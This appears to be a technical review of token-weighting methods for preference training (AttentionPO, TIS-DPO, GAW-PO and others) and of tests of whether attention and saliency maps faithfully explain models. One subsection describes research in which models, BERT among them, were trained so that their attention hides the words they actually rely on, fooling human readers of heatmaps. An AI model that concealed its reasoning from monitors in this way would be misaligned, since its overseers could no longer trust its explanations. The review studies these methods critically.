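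Some tokens in AttentionPO get a weight of 0 because of tokenisation rather than attention. The tokeniser can split the start and end of a response differently in the judging prompt and in training. Huang and colleagues look for the closest match between the two tokenisations and give any unmatched token a weight of 0. They report that more than 95% of tokens usually have a match.

### How many words a mask selects

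The number of words that SparsePO's masks select depends on how developers tune the training. A mask that marks the words behind a preference should select about the same number regardless of the tuning. In the film-review experiments, the share of zeros in the log-ratio mask fell from about 80% to as little as 20% during training, although the reviews and their labels stayed the same. The size of the fall depended on $\beta$, and the trend reversed above 0.8.

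Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that the mask first finds the most informative words and then gradually takes in others. This is possible, but the mask is already 80% zero at the start, when it has had little time to learn from the labels, so the early sparsity may come from the mask network's initial parameters. If the suggestion is right, the words selected early should predict the label better than those added later, but Christopoulou and colleagues don't report this comparison.

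Sparsity also varied with the task. Masks with 20% to 40% zeros worked best for summaries and code, and masks with 60% to 80% zeros worked best for dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Christopoulou and colleagues sensibly suggest that this is because a program may fail if almost any token is wrong, whereas one toxic term can be enough to reject a response. In the code experiments, sparsity stayed within about 4 to 6 points throughout training, so the large drift doesn't happen in every task. The differences between tasks are better evidence than the heatmaps that the masks respond to the kind of preference. But the training settings also differed between tasks, and for the dialogues Christopoulou and colleagues added an L1 term, which normally pushes values towards 0.

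### Examples that look right

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, colour the tokens in two responses by their estimated weights. The user in the example wants to use hacked customer data for marketing without getting caught. The preferred response calls this unethical and recommends asking customers for permission, while the rejected one suggests pseudonyms, encryption and firewalls. Liu and colleagues report that safety-related words have higher weights in the preferred response, and words promoting dangerous content have higher weights in the rejected one. They acknowledge some noise but conclude that the example validates their estimates.

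The preferred response has 44 words, and a reader might accept about a dozen of them as related to safety, including "unethical", "stolen", "consent" and "permission". If someone highlighted five of the 44 at random, they would include at least one of the dozen 81% of the time. Once a few highlighted words make sense, readers also tend to find reasons for the rest. Three more examples in the paper, about a pyramid scheme, offshore accounts and a neighbour's bank account, have the same limitation.

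Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to list the words that make a response harmless, then checked where these words ranked among the method's weights. Random weights would put them at about the 50th percentile on average.

| How Liu and colleagues made the two contrasting models | Average percentile of GPT-4's words | Safe responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, with normal and reversed labels | 88.3 | 96.7% |
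| Fine-tuning on chosen and on rejected responses | 77.8 | 89.6% |
| Opposite prompts | 69.1 | 75.9% |

The agreement is well above chance, and the versions that agree more with GPT-4 also produce safer models. But GPT-4 mostly picks content words, so any weights that favour content words over "the" and "of" would beat the 50th percentile. A comparison with weights based only on word rarity would show how much of the agreement goes beyond this. GPT-4's instructions also include a worked example that uses the same response about hacked data and lists "use", "any" and "addressed" beside "unethical" as its harmless words. Few people would choose "any", and the paper gives no source for the list. If the list came from the method's own weights, the example gave GPT-4 a hint about which words to choose. Even without a hint, agreement with GPT-4 would mainly show that the weights are plausible.

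In long responses, the average weight also rises with position, for both chosen and rejected responses, so a heatmap of the original weights would be darker towards the end. This pattern is hard to connect with anyone's reasons. Liu and colleagues attribute it to their DPO-trained models, which may give stronger signals with more context. When the researchers reduced the weights of later tokens by a fixed rule, the share of safe responses rose from 96.7% to 97.9%.

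The three examples from Dutulescu and colleagues are more detailed. In the first, the prompt asks for a list of drug combinations in JSON, a structured data format, with no other text. The rejected response puts the list inside a code block and invents a combination from a gene, ASS1, and a laboratory technique. The marker that opens the code block, the first part of "ASS1" and the wrong label on the invented pair all have high weights, while the correctly copied drug names have low weights. In the second, about travel times, the prompt doesn't forbid a code block, and the same opening marker has a low weight. In the third, about chemistry, the word "acid" has a high weight where it is wrong and a low weight where it is right.

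These contrasts rule out any explanation based only on the identity of the word, but not one based on predictability. A model that has just opened a code block is almost certain to close it, so the closing marker has a very small gradient, a score near zero and a weight near 0.5, whatever its effect on the answer. The same is true of the characters that complete "ASS1". A heatmap of improbable tokens might highlight many of the same places, because errors often occur at tokens to which the model assigned a low probability. Dutulescu and colleagues show no such heatmap, and they selected the examples and listed the errors themselves.

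The job-offer summary in Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper is better evidence in one respect, because they put in the errors themselves before colouring the text. However, the colours showed a finished model's log-ratios, and one edited summary can't show how often the colours would miss an error. Liu and colleagues nevertheless cite this work to support using the ratio between two models to estimate token rewards.

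A hand-picked example can show that a method sometimes puts high weights on sensible words. It can also refute a general claim, as the two uses of "acid" refute the idea that GAW-PO ignores context when it scores words. Finding out how often the weights are sensible would require selecting pairs at random, marking the relevant words before looking at the weights, and checking both the weights and a simple alternative, such as rarity, against those marks.

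### Uniform and random weights

Replacing the weights is a more demanding test. If the heatmaps look right but other weights train the model equally well, the benchmark results do not support the heatmaps. Three of the papers report this test.

| Method and measure | Method's own weights | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO, average of 11 benchmarks | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |
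| SparsePO, average leaderboard score | 8.14 | – | 7.51 |
| TIS-DPO, share of safe responses | 96.7% | 74.9% | 21% |

GAW-PO has the most careful control. Its weights lighten the penalty on rejected tokens, so Dutulescu and colleagues trained one model with every rejected token weighted at 0.489, the average of the real weights, and another with random weights between 0 and 1. Both used $\beta = 0.002$, where ordinary DPO loses almost all its performance. The model with uniform weights remained stable, so a lighter penalty accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary DPO. The remaining 2.09 points come from giving different tokens different weights.

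Most of that benefit is in coding. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, GAW-PO scored 75.35, compared with 62.40 for uniform weights and 53.88 for random weights. This benchmark accounts for 56% of the average gap between GAW-PO and uniform weights, and the average gap on the other ten is 1.00 point. On the four mathematics benchmarks, GAW-PO averaged 30.8 and both controls averaged 31.0, with most of the differences within one standard deviation.

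The coding result is also sensitive to how the chosen responses are averaged. Dutulescu and colleagues tried sorting these responses into clusters and comparing rejected tokens with several average directions instead of one. With four or eight clusters, the HumanEval+ score stayed at about 75.6. With two, it fell to 63.01, almost the same as with uniform weights. The two-cluster weights also come from gradients, and the paired chosen response still determined about two thirds of them. If the high score came from putting the penalty on coding errors, it is unclear why using two clusters would remove nearly all of the benefit when using four or eight does not.

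The random control isn't an exact match either, because its weights range from 0 to 1, more widely than GAW-PO's. Random weights did worse than uniform ones, so uneven weights may be harmful in themselves, and the wider range may explain part of the random weights' lower score. Shuffling GAW-PO's weights among the tokens of each response would avoid this problem by keeping the same values and changing only which token gets each one.

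SparsePO's result is much weaker. Christopoulou and colleagues ran this comparison on a model with 410 million parameters and a dataset of 7,000 pairs, and they report no repeated runs. The learned mask beat the random one by 0.63 points, 8.14 to 7.51. But 8.14 was the best score from five settings of weight decay, which limits the size of the mask network's parameters. When they changed only that setting, the learned mask's score ranged from 7.46 to 8.14, a range that includes the random mask's score.

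The individual benchmarks make the difference harder to interpret. The random mask scored higher than the learned one on four of the five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The learned mask's advantage came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions and counts twice in the average because it has two scores.

Christopoulou and colleagues also trained a mask whose values could only be 0 or 1, and it scored 7.01, below the random mask. A binary mask still selects which words count, which is what readers of a heatmap care about most, and removes only the gradations between them. If that selection were the main source of the benefit, the binary mask should have kept much of it. However, the results come from single runs and weight decay had a large effect, so the order of the three masks could easily change.

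The gap for TIS-DPO is far larger. The estimated weights gave 96.7% safe responses, while equal weights gave 74.9%, about the same as ordinary DPO at 74.4%. Because training the two contrasting models takes extra computation, Liu and colleagues also ran DPO for three epochs to match that computation, which raised its safe-response rate only to 79.8%.

The random weights are a doubtful comparison, however. Liu and colleagues describe them as random numbers between the two clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If they drew these numbers uniformly and used them directly, a quarter of the weights were negative, and training pushed those tokens in the wrong direction. The estimated weights can't be negative, because the formula takes an exponential. With the published settings, they lie between 0.61 and 4.48 in chosen responses and between 0.22 and 1.65 in rejected ones. The random weights were also positive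 if Liu and colleagues put the random numbers through the same exponential, but their wording suggests that they didn't. Negative weights would help explain why the share of safe responses fell to 21%, while the other two methods lost at most a few points with random weights.

The comparison with equal weights avoids this problem but leaves another explanation open. TIS-DPO may give chosen responses more weight overall, because the clamp allows weights of up to 4.48 for chosen tokens but only 1.65 for rejected ones. The three other pairs of limits that Liu and colleagues tested also favour chosen responses. They found that the weighted reward of chosen responses rose during TIS-DPO training on summaries but fell under DPO. A heavier overall weight on chosen responses could produce this difference even if the weights of individual tokens were inaccurate. Developers could test this by giving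 every chosen token the average estimated weight for chosen tokens, and every rejected token the average for rejected tokens.

When Liu and colleagues swapped the labels of 20% of the pairs, TIS-DPO's share of safe responses fell by 3.5 points and DPO's by 9.2. The weights for a swapped pair come from models trained mostly on correctly labelled pairs, so they may favour the safe words in a response labelled as the loser. This robustness is useful for training, but it means that the weights reflect the usual preference in the dataset, which can be the opposite of the preference labelled on a particular pair.

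### Attention from other layers and other models

Huang and colleagues report no run with random weights, but they tried several other sources of weights with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of responses that a judge model preferred to those of an earlier GPT-4 model. One version of the AlpacaEval score corrects for response length. MT-Bench is a quality score from 1 to 10.

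| Source of the weights | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 33.60 | 32.60 | 6.78 | 37.57 |
| Equal weights (DPO) | 49.02 | 44.72 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| Last-layer attention (AttentionPO) | 60.77 | 58.29 | 7.19 | 52.06 |
| Same, with the first token's attention restored | 61.14 | 57.27 | 6.93 | 51.64 |
| Attention combined over all layers | 54.84 | 54.87 | 6.71 | 48.23 |
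| Scores the model wrote out for each phrase | 57.95 | 57.76 | 6.89 | 61.41 |
| Attention from a weaker model | 48.54 | 44.67 | 6.99 | 45.71 |

Huang and colleagues normally correct the weight of the first token. Without this correction, the first token has about 8% of the total weight, which in a response of average length is nearly 30 times the weight of a typical token. They write that the model trained this way did worse on all benchmarks, but its length-corrected AlpacaEval score is slightly higher than the standard version's. Its other AlpacaEval score and its Arena-Hard score are within the range from three evaluations of the standard version. Only its MT-Bench score is clearly lower. A heatmap of the uncorrected weights would highlight opening words that Huang and colleagues consider unimportant, even though the model trained with those weights does nearly as well as the standard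 version.

They also tried attention weights from different layers. The last layer's weights worked best, which fits the idea that the weights reflect the model's verdict, but the first layer's worked better than those from the middle layers, where the model could already have been comparing the two responses. The first layer's weights can't reflect a judgement, because each position there has information only about its own token. The attention from the position that gives the verdict therefore depends only on which tokens are present and where.

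Attention rollout, which combines attention over all layers, did worse than using the last layer alone. Yet Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which rollout matched known token importance better than raw attention did. The earlier work used other models and tasks, but together the results suggest that a method that explains a model better may not produce better training weights.

The scores that the model wrote out did best on Arena-Hard, but the comparison is confounded. The model often failed to reproduce the response it was scoring, so Huang and colleagues could use only about 10,000 of the 60,000 pairs and trained for five epochs instead of one.

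Replacing a model's attention with another model's comes closest to testing whether it matters where the weights fall. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with attention from a weaker version of Llama, its AlpacaEval scores fell to the level of DPO. Since the method was the same, the source of the attention clearly mattered. More surprisingly, the weaker model did better with the stronger model's attention than with its own, scoring 58.21 instead of 49.72 on Arena-Hard and 27.74 instead of 20.23 on AlpacaEval. The more useful weights therefore reflected what the stronger model had attended to. They may have been closer to the reasons behind the labels, since a stronger model is probably a better judge, but they didn't describe how the trained model itself judged the pair.

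Length may contribute to AttentionPO's gains too. On Arena-Hard, the weaker model's responses averaged 1,157 tokens after AttentionPO and 921 after DPO. On AlpacaEval, AttentionPO scored higher than DPO (20.23 vs. 17.70), but lower after correction for length (21.55 vs. 22.88). For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the responses were of similar length and the AlpacaEval gain remained after the correction.

### Simple rules and repeated experiments

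Saini and colleagues report that Anisotropic DPO's word-count mask improves on DPO, so a method can outperform DPO without any information about why one response won. The mask may work by removing words that add noise to training. The improvement does not prove that the remaining words explain each preference, and many of them do not, since a rare word keeps its full weight even when it appears in both responses and has no bearing on the choice.

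Other researchers who ran TI-DPO found little or no gain. Huang and colleagues used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which then scored 34.57 on AlpacaEval, compared with 32.60 before preference training and 44.72 with DPO. The weaker model scored 4.77 with TI-DPO, compared with 4.63 before training. In experiments by Dutulescu and colleagues, TI-DPO averaged 40.91 on 11 benchmarks, slightly below DPO at 41.02.

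These results don't prove that TI-DPO weights the wrong words, because the learning rate can make a method succeed or fail however well its weights are placed. Huang and colleagues tuned TI-DPO's settings, but found it sensitive to numerical precision, and the original configuration worked much worse on their data. They say the cause of the poor results needs further investigation. Dutulescu and colleagues left out the method's second loss term and scaled the weights to average 1.

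The learning rate may have affected GAW-PO's headline result, a 0.97-point lead over DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1. In that comparison, GAW-PO had a learning rate of 0.00001 and DPO had one of 0.000002. When Dutulescu and colleagues used the higher rate for both, the two methods performed similarly at the larger values of $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ also had a greater effect than changing the weights. Uniform weights with $\beta$ at 0.002 scored 45.73, while GAW-PO's weights with $\beta$ at 0.1 scored 41.99.

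Gains also depend on the task. In the same experiments, TIS-DPO beat DPO by 0.32 points on mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, whereas Liu and colleagues had found a 22-point gain in safety. A few words may be enough to make a response unsafe, but a mathematical solution can go wrong in many places, so TIS-DPO's weights may be informative for safety preferences and nearly useless for mathematical ones.

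### What a performance gain proves

A higher score supports an interpretation of the weights only if that score would have been less likely had the interpretation been false. Scoring higher than DPO is weak support, because a lighter penalty, a different learning rate or a mask on common words can also raise the score. Scoring higher than uniform weights with the same average is stronger support, because it shows that varying the weights between tokens helped, as it did for GAW-PO in coding.

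The next step would be to shuffle the weights within each response. If performance drops, it matters which tokens get which weights. A second test would be to shuffle weights only among tokens with similar frequency, position and predictability. If performance drops again, the weights contain useful information beyond those three properties. None of the four papers with heatmaps or token lists reports either test.

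Even passing both tests would show only that a method's weights are useful for training. The most natural explanation of why they help is the one built into the formula. For GAW-PO, that explanation is interference with the chosen responses, which need not involve the annotator's reasons.

The usefulness of weights can even conflict with their agreement with the label. Suppose annotators often prefer a response for its bold headings when they should be judging its correctness. Weights that matched their reasons would emphasise the headings. Weights that emphasised the facts instead would be less faithful to what the label rewarded, but they would probably train a more accurate model and score higher on a benchmark of correct answers.

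## Experiments on attention and saliency as explanations

AttentionPO takes its token weights from attention, and TI-DPO takes part of its weights from saliency. Researchers had long used both to explain the predictions of trained models, and from 2018 several groups tested whether these explanations were faithful. They mostly studied small text and image classifiers, so their exact numbers are outdated. But some of the reasons they found for misleading heatmaps also apply to large language models, and developers could run several of the same tests on token weights.

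### Attention compared with other measures

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and were the usual choice before transformers. Their main model produced a vector for each word that also reflected the words on both sides, then averaged the vectors using attention weights. A final layer turned the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

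Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared attention with the gradient of the output and with the change in the output when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two measures rank the words identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They repeated the comparison for a simpler model in which each word's vector held no information about neighbouring words. The ranges in the table cover the classes that the models predicted.

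| Task | Attention and gradients, recurrent model | Attention and word removal, recurrent model | Attention and gradients, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A tau of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient put a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, when half would agree by chance. Gradients and word removal generally agreed better with each other than with attention. Jain and Wallace don't treat either measure as the truth, and they acknowledge that many irrelevant words in a text could lower tau. But agreement was much higher for the simpler model on the same texts. They suspect the recurrent layer lowers agreement because it can spread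 information about any word across the whole text. The attention that a heatmap shows on one word may then be attention to a mixture of many words.

Their other experiment changed only the trained model's attention weights. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. When they shuffled the weights among the words, the median change in this prediction was 0.006. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that barely changed the prediction, and found a set that emphasised "was". A reader would accept a heatmap of either set of weights as an explanation, but the two contradict each other. Jain and Wallace found many such cases in every dataset. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

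### Removing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention correctly ranks the importance of the vectors it combines, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models classified questions by topic and predicted the star ratings of reviews, with five or ten classes.

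Some of these models attended to whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the most attention usually changed the output more than removing a random one, as we would expect if attention measures importance. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision. This is partly because of redundancy, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another, starting with the most attended, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Ranking the items by the gradient with respect to each attention weight often required fewer removals than ranking them by attention. For every model with an encoder, a layer that mixes information between words, the documents on which the gradient ranking required fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by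 at least 1.6 to 1. For some models that attended to individual words, the decision didn't change until nearly all the words had been removed.

Without an encoder, the decision changed much sooner, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion. Once an earlier layer has mixed the words together, attention can be a poor guide to the words even if it is a reasonable guide to the vectors it weights.

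### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately from the model that computes them, so no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Choosing new weights for each text also leaves a lot of freedom, because the average film review in the data has 179 weights and the output is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. They proposed four tests, using the same kind of recurrent network.

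Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the learned attention with equal weights. The F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 for film reviews, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news topics. They argue that a task can't settle whether attention explains anything if the model doesn't need attention for that task. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. Attention hardly varied between these models on short film-review sentences, but it varied a great deal on hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis. This variation makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less surprising.

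In a stricter search for alternative attention patterns, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. On film reviews, one such adversarial model had an F1 score of 0.905, slightly above the original's, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. They therefore accept that very different attention can accompany the same predictions, but maintain that the earlier method greatly exaggerated how easily this happens.

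Their last test is the most relevant to token weighting. They took the attention weights from one model and fixed them in a second, simpler network that processed each word without its context. The table gives the second network's F1 scores.

| Source of the fixed weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
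| The simple network's own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Attention from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Attention from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention helped a network that hadn't computed it, so it contained information about which words matter for the task. This makes AttentionPO's gains less surprising, because AttentionPO also passes attention from a judging model to another learning process. But the test measures how useful the weights are to a different model. The adversarial model for film reviews made accurate predictions with its own attention, yet the same attention was a bad guide for the simple network. That result doesn't make the attention a less faithful record of the adversarial model.

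Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the explanation needs to be plausible or faithful, and they caution anyone hoping for a single faithful one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which reviews the dispute, cites later arguments that it also depends heavily on the task.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can make a model's attention misleading on purpose. They chose tasks in which certain words were known to help, such as "she" and "he" for guessing the gender of a biography's subject. They then added a penalty to the training loss,

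$$-\lambda \log(1-a),$$

where $a$ is the share of attention on those words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For BERT, an early transformer, one version of the penalty applied to whichever attention head attended to the words most. The table compares that version with normal training.

| Task | Accuracy without the words | Normal training: accuracy | Normal training: attention on the words | With the penalty: accuracy | With the penalty: attention on the words |
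|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% | under 0.001% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% | under 0.0001% |
| Film review with an irrelevant sentence added | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.2% | under 0.001% |

In the last task, the designated words were the entire film review. In a heatmap, the model would appear to ignore the review and use only the irrelevant sentence, but a model that did so would be right about half the time.

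Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students heatmaps from a recurrent model that relied on gender to tell surgeons from other physicians. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, but none when they saw the manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, not far below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones.

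The models kept their accuracy in at least two ways. Recurrent models copied the information to neighbouring words before the attention step. When Pruthi and colleagues removed all remaining attention from the gender words, one such model still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. A model that could not copy information lengthened the hidden words' vectors instead. An attention weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 50 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1, but a heatmap shows only the weights.

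AttentionPO takes its weights from a frozen reference model, so its training gives the model no incentive to hide what it attends to. The copying and the uneven vector lengths are still a concern, because both can occur without such an incentive.

### Attention in large language models

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests attention in a language model told not to use a certain word. If attention explained why the model sometimes obeys and sometimes uses the word anyway, its attention to the instruction should differ between the two cases. When the model had a strong tendency to produce the forbidden word, the word's mention in the instruction received an average attention of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal, not a direct indicator of what information the model uses.

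These are averages over all heads, so a difference in only a few heads could be averaged out. AttentionPO also averages over heads. Huang and colleagues suggest that selecting particular heads might give better weights, though they expect the best choice to differ between models.

They don't assume that attention is interpretable, but their method starts from the hypothesis that the tokens a model attends to most when judging two responses are more important. These positions are compatible if "important" means useful to emphasise in training, which benchmark scores can test. If it means that the tokens caused the model's judgement, the hypothesis needs the kind of evidence that Jain and Wallace or Serrano and Smith looked for.

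The mixing of words that caused problems in recurrent networks also occurs in transformers. In Llama 3, the vector for each token can contain information from all the tokens before it. By the last layer, the vector at "capital" in "Canberra is the capital" may represent the whole claim, and the model may attend to it when checking whether the claim is true. This only puts the colour in an odd place in a heatmap, but in a loss it affects training, because the weight multiplies the log-ratio of "capital" alone. If "capital" had 60% of the attention and "Canberra" had 10%, their weights would be 2.4 and 0.4, and the largest weight would go to a word that both responses share.

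The verdict, "A" or "B", may also already be determined before the last layer attends to anything, because the position that gives it has gathered information in all the earlier layers. A developer could check this with Serrano and Smith's test by setting the last layer's attention to the most heavily weighted tokens to zero and seeing whether the verdict changes. They doubted that we could learn much about language models from changed decisions, since almost any change to the input can alter the next word, but a judge restricted to "A" and "B" avoids that problem.

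### Randomising the model and the labels

The critics of attention judged it against gradients, but gradient-based explanations had problems too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of such explanations and applied them to image classifiers. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. A random network has learned nothing, so an explanation of what the network learned ought to change. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance.

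Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same map for a random network as for a trained one. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, randomisation scrambled the signs of the scores almost immediately, but their sizes still showed the outline of a bird. Someone judging by eye could have accepted the map as an explanation of a network whose weights had been randomised.

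*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods which leave the gradient calculation unmodified respond to the parameter test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backprop passed. Passing shows only that a map depends on the trained model, and such a map can still highlight the wrong features.

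Applying the parameter test to token weights would separate the two parts of TI-DPO's formula. The gradient scores should change when the model's parameters are randomised, but the bell-shaped prior would not, because it depends only on position. If the prior enters the formula unnormalised, it dominates the weights in long responses, and a random network would produce nearly the same heatmap for them as a trained one. Yang and colleagues call the gradient part "causal", but the term describes at most its relation to the model's next-token prediction.

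The label test is a bigger problem for AttentionPO, because its weights don't depend on the preference labels at all. Adebayo and colleagues write that an explanation that doesn't change when the labels are shuffled "cannot possibly explain mechanisms that depend on the relationship" between inputs and labels. The same applies to weights based on word counts, as in Anisotropic DPO, or on activations, as in MaPO. These weights may still fall on the words that annotators cared about, but this needs to be checked against the labels.

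Labels might still affect TI-DPO's importance weights indirectly, through the model being trained. One could measure this effect by training one copy of the model on the real labels and another on shuffled labels, then comparing the importance weights the two copies produce for the same responses.

### Removing features and retraining

Many tests of saliency delete the highlighted features and measure how much worse the model performs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that deletion also produces inputs unlike any in the model's training data, so the model may perform worse even if the deleted features didn't matter. Their remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), deletes the features from both the training and the test images and then trains a new model from scratch.

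Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. After retraining on images damaged in the same way, the classifier reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar appearance of the images.

Hooker and colleagues deleted the pixels that each saliency method ranked highest. On three image datasets, with five training runs per condition, plain gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients were no better than random rankings at finding the informative pixels. Three other methods add noise to the image many times and combine the resulting maps. Two of these did much better, but the third, which simply averages the maps, did worse than a single map.

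ROAR can miss a feature that the original model relied on heavily, because deleting it may not reduce accuracy if another feature carries the same information. ROAR also tests a retrained model, so it measures whether features are informative for the task more directly than whether the original model used them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the benchmark consistently favours blurry maps.

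In their deletion test, Saini and colleagues didn't retrain PairRM after removing words from the responses, so part of the fall in its agreement with the human labels may have come from the broken text alone. A ROAR version of the test would delete the most heavily weighted words from every preference pair and train a new reward model on what was left. If that model predicted the labels less well than one trained after random deletions, the heavily weighted words would have held information about the preference. The weights would add something to simple rules only if deleting words by weight also hurt the predictions more than deleting them by rarity.

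TI-DPO relies on a single gradient for each token, much like the plain gradients that did poorly in ROAR. Results from images may not transfer to text, but the method's own ablation also gives reason for caution. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with several kinds of weights and reported scores in six areas, including mathematics, code and reliability. The six scores average 55.2 with random weights, 56.6 with equal weights, 58.5 with gradient weights alone and 60.7 with gradients and the position prior together. Just over half of the gain over equal weights appeared only when they added the position prior, which ignores the words. If the prior was unnormalised, adding it also made the weights much larger overall, which could have affected the score.

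### Disagreement and impossibility

Different explanation methods often give different answers about the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues found that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed ran into this in their daily work. *Order in the Court* (2021) includes attention in a wider survey of disagreement, and notes that some researchers ask why the faithfulness of attention matters when saliency methods already exist. One reply, based on ROAR, is that the usual saliency methods may do no better than chance. When attention and gradients disagree, as Jain and Wallace found, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

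*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a training objective. This spares practitioners from choosing between conflicting explanations, but the agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right, because the model was trained to produce it.

Token weights from different training methods also disagree. For "Canberra is the capital", TI-DPO's prior favours "is" and "the", the two words that Anisotropic DPO masks. Each set of weights correctly describes its own training run, so this disagreement is not the problem it would be between two explanations of the same finished model. The weights conflict only when someone offers both as the reason for the annotator's choice.

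Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that choosing a better formula can't settle some disagreements of this kind. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for a baseline, such as a blank image. A linear method's scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorems also assume that the possible models are at least moderately varied, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, the scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input or whether it relies on a spurious feature.

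For example, suppose a model has a single feature and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. Completeness then requires the feature's score to be 1. Between those two points, one such model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1, while another's might rise to 2 before falling back to 1. A small increase in the feature from its actual value would raise the first model's output and lower the second's, yet the feature has the same score in both. The assumption of variety ensures that both kinds of model are possible.

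*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that such a result is unsurprising for complicated models with many linear pieces, and proves a different limit for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features together. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then evaluating the model repeatedly. In preference training, this would mean changing "Canberra" to another city and looking at the new score instead of using a heatmap.

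The theorems assume that an attribution method is complete and linear, so they don't apply to most token weights. TI-DPO's gradient scores are neither, because they have no sign and are scaled to add up to 1. That exemption doesn't make them more informative. Cao, Zhang and colleagues divide a reward among pieces of text by approximating Shapley values, which have both properties when computed exactly. A Shapley value measures how much a phrase adds to the reward on average, compared with leaving it out, but not whether a slightly different phrase would have raised the reward more.

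### A causal role in training

One of the main objections to attention heatmaps does not apply to weights in a loss. Jain and Wallace could often shuffle the attention in a finished model and get almost the same prediction, but shuffling the weights in a preference loss generally changes the gradient and so the next training step. A saved record of AttentionPO's weights is therefore better evidence of what training emphasized than a heatmap of attention in the finished model.

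A weight has this advantage because of its place in the loss, regardless of how it was computed. Suppose a programming error moved every attention weight one token to the right, so that the weight meant for "Canberra" multiplied the log-ratio of "is". A record of the shifted weights would still describe the training signal exactly, but it would be wrong about what the judging model attended to, and the loss would not reveal the mistake.

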